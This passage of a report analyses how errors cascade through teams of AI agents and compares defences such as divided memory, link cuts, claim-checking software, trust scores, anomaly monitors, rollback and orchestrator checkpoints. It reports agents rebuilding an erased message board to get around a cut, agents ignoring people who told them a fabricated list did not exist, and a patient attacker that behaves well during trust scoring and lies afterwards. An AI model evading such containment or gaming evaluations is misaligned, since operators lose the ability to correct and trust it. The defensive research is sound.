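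| Memory | Spectral radius | Growth factor at β/δ = 0.25 | Pairs of workers sharing a store | Connected pairs of agents if the orchestrator stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 60 |
| One store per team | 3.52 | 0.88 | 40 | 60 |
| One store for everyone | 5.09 | 1.27 | 190 | 276 |

Dividing the memory brings the growth factor below 1, so a small error dies out. But workers can no longer look up what other teams have found, so they have to ask through their supervisors and the orchestrator or repeat the work. The memory also no longer connects the teams if the orchestrator fails.

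The protection is limited, because errors can still pass between teams through the supervisors and the orchestrator. At β/δ = 0.3 the growth factor is 1.06 even with divided stores. The calculation also assumes that a store loses false entries as fast as agents recover. If it recovers at a fraction r of their rate, the threshold b for β/δ satisfies

(1 − 4b²)(1 − 5b²/r) = 5b².

At β/δ = 0.25, errors die out only if r, the stores' recovery rate relative to the agents', is above about 54%. If stores recover a tenth as fast as agents, the threshold for β/δ is 0.134, so errors would grow. An operator who divides the memory therefore still has to clear errors from it.

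The evidence for dividing memory is weaker than one might expect from the arithmetic. In their survey, Jing and colleagues suggest that partitioned memory, separate privileges and network monitoring may be more robust than general prompt filters. They cite AgentSafe, which restricts the data agents can share, but they present the comparison with filters as a possibility, not a measured result.

Bulkheads can also protect capacity. If each of the twenty workers has its own limit of three calls a minute, instead of sharing a limit of 60, a worker stuck in a loop cannot use up the others' calls. But a worker that legitimately needs ten calls cannot use the ones that others leave unused.

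### Cutting links before the error crosses

A firebreak works only if the error has not yet crossed it. Suppose a worker in the 25-agent hierarchy starts with an error, every affected agent passes it to all its neighbours each round, and nobody corrects it. The operator responds by cutting the four links between the orchestrator and the supervisors.

| Links cut after round | Agents already affected | Agents affected in the end |
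|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 |

After two rounds, the error has reached the orchestrator but no other supervisor, so the cut still saves 18 agents. One round later, it has reached every supervisor, and cutting the links saves no agents. If the error starts with the orchestrator, the cut has to come before the first round.

The cut also has to cover shared resources. If all workers share one memory, cutting the same four links after the first round protects only the orchestrator, because the error still reaches the other three teams through the memory.

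In real teams, there can be very little time to stop an error from spreading. In *From Spark to Fire*, a planted error reached much of a star-shaped team by the second message step, and nearly all of two groups with a shared conversation by the third. When correction came at step 2, the team had an average of 1.0 round of contaminated work to undo, compared with 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

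An operator can avoid this race by leaving a permanent gap between the teams, but then they can never work together directly. An emergency cut lets them cooperate normally until it is used, but workers run out of tasks if it lasts. Agents may also find a way around the cut, as OpenAI's test agents did when they replaced their erased message board within days.

Under a threshold rule, cutting a supervisor's link to the orchestrator can make failures within its team worse, because the supervisor may then fail after fewer of its workers have failed. Losing the orchestrator can have the same effect.

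### Blocking individual claims

An operator can block false claims between agents without cutting the connection that carries them. *From Spark to Fire* tests software that does this. The software intercepts each message, splits it into separate claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the software returns the message to its sender with the evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.

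Claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts are harder to handle. The lightest mode passes them on with a warning label. A balanced mode checks them only if they come from influential agents, such as those that summarise or make decisions, and a strict mode checks them all. The checks use a database and a language model, GPT-4o-mini. If a sender keeps resubmitting a contradicted claim, the software eventually drops the claim. *From Spark to Fire* calls this cap on retries a circuit breaker, but the cap has no half-open state and doesn't cut any connections.

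The researchers tested the software on a chain, a star and a group with a shared conversation, using plain false claims and claims disguised as company policy or urgent security fixes. They compared it with agents that reviewed their own messages, the AGrail guardrail, which screened whole messages, and a guard that checked whether each handoff followed a permitted route.

| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Usable result free of the claim | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
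|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim tracking, cheapest | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Route guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads or writes, and they largely determine its cost. The strict mode uses 2.7 times as many tokens as the cheapest mode and protects another 5% of runs. AGrail and the route guard usually kept the false claim out but rarely left the team with a usable result, so counting only infections would make them look more effective than they were.

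The 89% is an average for the mode with the fewest checks, and some results were lower. In the star-shaped team, that mode kept out claims disguised as company policy in only 58% of runs. Each of the three modes kept out fake security warnings in 77% of runs with the same team, so the extra checks brought no benefit there.

A further test shows that detecting false claims helps little unless the software also blocks them. With blocking switched off, the software still checked claims and used nearly five times as many tokens, yet only 3% of final results were free of the false claim, compared with 2% with no defence. However, the attackers did not adapt to the defence, and the method needs a reliable source to check claims against. If the software confirms a false claim, it will then treat true claims that contradict it as errors.

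### Lowering trust in unreliable agents

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* tests a defence that keeps every link but reduces the influence of agents that are often wrong. The system's owner asks the agents questions with known answers and scores their responses before they hear from others. Each agent's trust score then appears beside its messages, and the other agents are instructed to follow the sources with the highest scores.

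In the warm-up version, scores are set permanently after ten questions. An agent's score is the square of its accuracy, so one that gets 80% right receives 0.64. In the updating version, every agent starts at 0.5, and the owner revises the scores on a random 20% of the questions in the main test. A third version combines the two. The table shows the share of honest agents that an attacker turned from a right answer to a wrong one. The patient attacker answers correctly during the warm-up and lies afterwards.

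| Model | No defence | Updating | Warm-up | Warm-up, patient attacker | Both, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The warm-up works well against an attacker that always lies. But if an attacker waits to lie until the scores are frozen, the frozen scores are worse than no defence, because the other agents have been instructed to believe it. Continuing to update the scores undoes much of this damage, though for three of the five models the patient attacker still does better than an ordinary attacker does against no defence. An attacker that lies only about the one decision it is targeting would be even harder to catch, because the test questions may never cover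 that decision.

Trust scores also have a weakness at hubs. In a star network, an outer agent receives messages only from the hub, so in the study's opinion equation the hub keeps its full influence on that agent however low the hub's score is. A real agent can still see the low score and keep its own answer, but it has no other source.

### Detecting a cascade from the pattern of interactions

Some defences look for unusual patterns of influence instead of checking facts. G-Safeguard, published in 2025, builds a graph of the messages between agents, uses a neural network to find compromised agents, and isolates them. CASPIAN, the 2026 system by Venkatesh and colleagues, raises an alarm when the influence between agents grows and its main patterns become more closely coupled, but it does not stop the cascade.

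Venkatesh and colleagues compared CASPIAN and G-Safeguard on teams of agents built with AutoGen. At a false-alarm rate of 5% on harmless runs, CASPIAN detected 87% of attacks and G-Safeguard 62%. Within five turns of the start of an attack, CASPIAN had detected 79% and G-Safeguard 48%. CASPIAN added less than 1% to the time per turn, or at most about 0.3 seconds. Its advantage is less certain in a debate framework, where its detection rate is 84% in the comparison but only 72% to 76% in a breakdown by type of attack.

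Even a 5% false alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. Across all the frameworks, CASPIAN detected 79% of attacks at that rate. If one run in a hundred contained an attack, 10,000 runs would produce 79 correct alarms and 495 false ones. An operator who shut down the team at every alarm would be wrong about six times out of seven. A milder first response, such as pausing writes to shared memory while a slower check runs, would reduce the disruption from false alarms.

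An operator who cuts off a single agent could also isolate the wrong one. CASPIAN's top suspect was the true origin in 73% to 86% of successful attacks, depending on the framework and test set. CASPIAN also took an average of 1.5 to 2.7 turns to confirm a cascade after it began. That may be fast enough for a long chain, but in a star the error could have reached most of the team by then.

### Rolling back contaminated memory

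Containment stops an error from spreading further but does not remove it from the agents and stores it has already reached. Reid and colleagues recommend regular checkpoints, so that an operator can return a long task to its last good state. Jing and colleagues caution that restoring that state is much harder with several agents and a shared memory than with one agent.

A rollback has to follow a certain order:

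1. Stop all writes to the shared memory, so that affected agents cannot contaminate it again.
2. Find the earliest false entry and restore a checkpoint from before it.
3. Reset every agent that has read the memory since then, including its private notes.
4. Test the agents before reconnecting them.

Restoring a checkpoint discards more work the longer the error went unnoticed. Suppose each of twenty workers writes ten entries an hour, the system saves a checkpoint every hour, and the operator notices a false entry after five hours. Restoring the last good checkpoint can discard up to six hours of work, or 1,200 entries, most of them probably correct. With a separate store for each team of five, the operator loses at most 300 entries if the error has stayed in one team. Recording the source of each entry would reduce the loss further, because the operator could delete only the false entry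 and those that depend on it.

Reid and colleagues describe a case that shows why deleting one false statement may not be enough. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, could not find the list and created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Correcting o3 alone would have left the file and the other agents' memories in place.

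Rollback cannot undo actions outside the system. Restoring the forecasting agent's memory would not cancel the rush orders for 105,000 units.

### Official guidance and the evidence for it

The report by Reid and colleagues is the most detailed official guidance on these failures. Australia's industry department commissioned it from the Gradient Institute and published it in August 2026, without committing the government to act on it. To prevent cascades when one organisation runs all the agents, the report recommends using fixed workflows for tasks that don't need agents, passing information in a set format, using different models, and checking the final result against the original request. For recovery, it recommends checks between stages and rollback.

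The report describes set formats as "among the highest-impact cascade-prevention moves available". In its example, a travel assistant leaves the departure airport blank, and the booking agent asks for it instead of guessing. A set format is good at exposing missing information, but it could accept 105,000 in place of 10,500 because both are valid numbers. The report also cites a test of a planner, an executor and a critic in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. This is a strong reason to check plans early, but it does not show how many errors a set format would prevent.

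The evidence for using different models is mixed. Agents that make different mistakes can correct each other, but the false contact list spread through a group that already included models from several companies. Reid and colleagues therefore conclude that diversity can weaken a cascade without preventing it.

OWASP (2025), an open-source community that publishes security guidance, included cascading failures in its first list of the ten main risks for AI agents. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to the list, which is expert opinion rather than the result of a controlled test. The measures against cascades include isolation boundaries, temporary credentials, tamper-evident logs, and circuit breakers between the agent that plans and the agent that acts, according to *OWASP ASI08*, a summary by PointGuard AI, which sells such protections.

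A breaker in that position would catch a planner that has crashed. To catch one that confidently issues unsafe steps, the breaker would have to respond to failed checks instead of error codes and hold the plan until the checks are complete.

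## Where to place limited protection

Every check takes time and tokens, so an operator who can't protect a whole network has to choose which nodes to protect. Suppose a protected node may receive an error but never passes it on. Protecting a node then limits the spread of errors as much as removing it would, but the node still does its work. Network scientists call this immunisation. The results on losing nodes therefore apply in reverse, because a network that is hard to break up by removing nodes is also hard to protect by immunising them.

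### Random, hub-first and acquaintance immunisation

The simplest method is to protect nodes at random. The share that must be protected equals the share that must be lost at random to break up the network. This is 75% for a random network with an average degree of 4, and nearly all nodes for a large power-law network with an exponent between 2 and 3. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* uses this result to explain why computer viruses survived so long despite antivirus software. Each owner decides whether to install it, which is much like protecting computers at random. Companies that decide separately whether to check their agents could have the same problem.

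Hub-first immunisation protects the best-connected nodes. It requires protecting far fewer nodes than random immunisation, but the operator has to know how many links each node has. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, proposed a method for networks that nobody can map. The operator picks a random node, asks it to name a random neighbour and protects that neighbour. The method tends to select hubs because more links lead to them.

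| Method | What the operator has to know | Share to protect in a large power-law network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | Nearly all nodes |
| Acquaintance | One neighbour of each node picked | About 25% |
| Hub-first | The degree of every node | About 2% to 6% |

The hub-first range comes from the two calculations of targeted removal for an exponent of 2.5. All three shares are for a failure that spreads through every contact, and a less contagious failure takes less protection to stop. Acquaintance immunisation is also harder to manipulate than a method that relies on nodes to report their own contacts. An agent trying to avoid checks could understate its own links, but it could not control which neighbours other agents name.

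In the 25-agent hierarchy, the acquaintance method selects a supervisor 84% of the time, because a worker can name only its supervisor. It selects the orchestrator 2.7% of the time, less often than a random choice would (4%). The method finds agents with many contacts but can miss the one with the most traffic and authority.

Protecting hubs first is not always the best use of limited protection. In *Inverse targeting*, Schneider, Mihaljev and Herrmann (2011) identified the nodes that contribute least to keeping the network connected and protected those last. This method was up to 14% more efficient than hub-first protection on model networks and up to 33% more efficient on two real ones. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues add that protecting a node in a densely connected core can do little to stop a failure, even if a failure starting at that node would spread effectively, because failures that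 start elsewhere can take other routes around it.

### Which of the 25 agents to protect

For a simple contagion, we can calculate the effect of protecting a node by deleting it from the table of connections and recalculating the spectral radius. The second column of radii is for a team in which all twenty workers read from and write to one shared memory.

| Protected | Radius without a shared memory | Radius with a shared memory |
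|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 5.09 |
| One worker | 2.97 | 4.97 |
| One supervisor | 2.83 | 4.95 |
| The orchestrator | 2.24 | 5.00 |
| The memory | – | 3 |
| All four supervisors | 0 | 4.47 |
| All four supervisors and the memory | – | 0 |
| All twenty workers | 2 | 2 |

Without a shared memory, the orchestrator is the best single node to protect. Protecting it confines an error to one supervisor and five workers. Protecting all twenty workers lowers the radius only slightly further.

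If an operator can protect four agents, the best choice is the four supervisors, without the orchestrator. Every link in the hierarchy has a supervisor at one end, so protecting all four stops an error from spreading at all. Protecting the orchestrator and three supervisors leaves one branch intact, and the radius stays at 2.24. An operator who adds protection one agent at a time, starting with the best single choice, would miss the best set of four. *Combinatorial Trace Method for Network Immunization* (2019) explains that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network. For this team, a computer needs to test only 12,650 sets of four.

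A supervisor counts as protected only if it stops errors both from its workers and from the orchestrator above it. If it checks its workers' results but follows every instruction from above, it can still pass an orchestrator's mistake to five workers.

The shared memory changes the order completely. Protecting the orchestrator then lowers the radius less than protecting any other agent, even a worker, because errors can pass between teams through the memory. Protecting the memory brings the radius back to 3, but the operator would need a reliable way to recognise every false entry and block it before a worker reads it.

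### Thresholds and overload

These rankings do not apply to threshold contagion, where Cachero found that strengthening hubs brought almost no benefit. *Streamlined approach to mitigation of cascading failure in complex networks* (2024) finds that nodes of medium degree intensify such cascades. Among the nodes that a single failed neighbour can topple, the best to protect are therefore those with the most links. If φ is 0.2, these nodes have five links.

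When the danger is overload, shutting down little-used nodes can protect the rest. Motter studied this in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, using the traffic model he had developed with Lai. Every node in that model sends and receives traffic, so a little-used node creates more load than it handles, and shutting it down relieves the busy nodes.

Motter simulated power-law networks of 5,000 nodes, each with 50% more capacity than it normally needed, and removed the five most heavily loaded nodes. Without a defence, about 6% of the network remained in one connected piece. Shutting down a suitable share of the least-loaded nodes immediately after the attack raised this to about 60%. Shutting down too few did not stop the cascade, and when more than about 40% of the nodes were shut down, nearly all the damage came from the defence itself.

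The same approach works for the three orchestrators that each handle 100 tasks an hour and have 20% spare capacity. When one stops, the other two can handle 240 tasks an hour between them, but 300 arrive. If the operator pauses the workers responsible for the 60 least important tasks before the remaining two orchestrators crash, both stay within their limits.

Connections to another team can also absorb extra work, up to a point. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes, where each node had three links inside its own network. Load arrived one unit at a time, and a node that reached its capacity passed one unit to each neighbour, which could overload them in turn. The chance of a cascade hitting more than half of a network fell by about 70% as the share of nodes linked to the other network rose from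 0.1% to about 7.5%. The chance rose again with more links than that.

A few links let the other network absorb excess load, but many links let that network's cascades spread back, and the capacity they add lets more load build up across the whole system. Even with the best number of links for each network, small cascades were more common than in isolated networks, and the largest cascades across both networks together were bigger. The best number of links also differed between networks with different capacities. The 7.5% figure is specific to this model, and the benefit applies only to load, since a false claim doesn't shrink when two teams share it.

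### Adding protection during a cascade

An operator might prefer to wait for signs of trouble before paying for protection. In *Control of cascading failures using protective measures*, Fazli, Khanjanianpak and Azimi-Tafreshi (2024) tested this approach on 3,000 nodes that could buy protection during a threshold cascade. Protection raised a node's threshold and, if the node still failed, halved its influence on its neighbours. Each node compared payoffs with a random neighbour and tended to adopt the choice with the higher payoff.

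When the penalty for failure was small, nodes dropped protection at first and returned to it only after the cascade had spread widely. When the penalty was large, the result depended on how well protection worked. Weak protection did not stop the cascade, strong protection ended it, and at intermediate strengths the same settings could lead to either outcome. Once a cascade had ended, nodes dropped protection, which left them exposed to the next one.

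A central controller can act sooner than nodes that copy their neighbours. *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (2026) describes a system that predicts the effects of possible corrective actions on a simulated power grid. In one case, without intervention, ten lines shut down automatically and the grid failed, but early corrective actions brought the load back below the limit. The method depends on an accurate model of the grid, and operators have no comparable model of how a team of AI agents will react.

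### The orchestrator as a checkpoint

The case for a central orchestrator is that every result passes through it, so one good check can cover the whole team. The most cited evidence comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team design, using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team had three working agents. In independent teams, a program joined the agents' answers without comparing them. In decentralised teams, the agents debated each other. Centralised teams added an orchestrator that checked the agents' work, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and direct contact between workers.

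| Design | Error amplification | Tasks solved | Extra turns compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | – |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 58% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 263% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 515% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 285% |

The figure of 17.2 estimates, from records of the agents' work, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers independent teams gave. Kim and colleagues put the factor for failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table imply about 1.2 for independent teams and 1.0 for centralised ones. After Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences, such as efficiency, error amplification by itself did not significantly predict how well a team performed.

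The comparison also can't separate the benefit of a hub from the benefit of checking. The independent teams had no checks, while the decentralised teams checked each other's work without an orchestrator and solved slightly more tasks than the centralised ones. Nobody corrupted the orchestrators, so the results don't show what happens when the agent that checks the others' work is hostile.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) makes the value of a checkpoint depend on d, the share of errors it catches. If n workers have separate subtasks, each makes an error with probability p, and any surviving error spoils the job, the chance of failure is

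1 − (1 − p·(1 − d))^n.

With twenty workers and p = 1%, 18% of jobs fail without a check. An orchestrator that catches 80% of errors lowers this to 4%, while one that catches 20% lowers it only to 15%.

The orchestrator also makes errors of its own. If it spoils 1% of jobs, it needs to catch only about 5% of the workers' errors to be worth having. If attackers concentrate on the orchestrator and it spoils 10% of jobs, it needs to catch about 52%. The case against central checkpoints is therefore strongest where an attacker can choose a target and the orchestrator is bad at detecting errors.

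An orchestrator catches some kinds of error better than others. Kim and colleagues found that agents left out necessary information in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. The rate of numerical errors fell much less, from 23.2% to 18.3%. An orchestrator can notice a missing part by comparing a result with the original request, but it may need the source data, a second answer or a test to recognise a wrong number.

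Giving the orchestrator the strongest available model may not solve this. Kim and colleagues compared teams of strong workers under a weak orchestrator with teams of weak workers under a strong one on a web research test. The teams with strong workers scored 2 to 5 percentage points higher in all three model families. These differences are small, and the test measured ordinary performance, not resistance to a corrupted worker.

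### A second orchestrator

A backup orchestrator is useful if the first one crashes. If each is down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down only 0.01% of the time. But if both run on the same model service, an outage of that service stops both.

A second orchestrator on the same model is even weaker protection against wrong decisions, because it is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose each orchestrator makes the wrong decision on 1% of jobs:

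| Relation between their errors | Both wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% |
| Correlated at 0.391, as Kohli measured between different models | 0.4% |
| Identical | 1% |

Two copies of one model probably fall between the last two rows. Using different models helps, but it can make the team less capable. In the web research test, centralised teams with mixed models scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model, although six of the seven combinations paired a strong model with a weak one.

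Comparing two orchestrators' decisions can reveal a mistake when they disagree, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. To find out, the operator needs a test, a third opinion or a person who can judge the work.

A second orchestrator also gives errors another route between teams. If both are active and linked to all four supervisors, the spectral radius rises from 3 to √13, or about 3.61. The radius stays at 3 if the second is a backup that connects only after the first stops. The backup should start from records saved before any known error, since the first orchestrator's latest notes could contain its mistakes.
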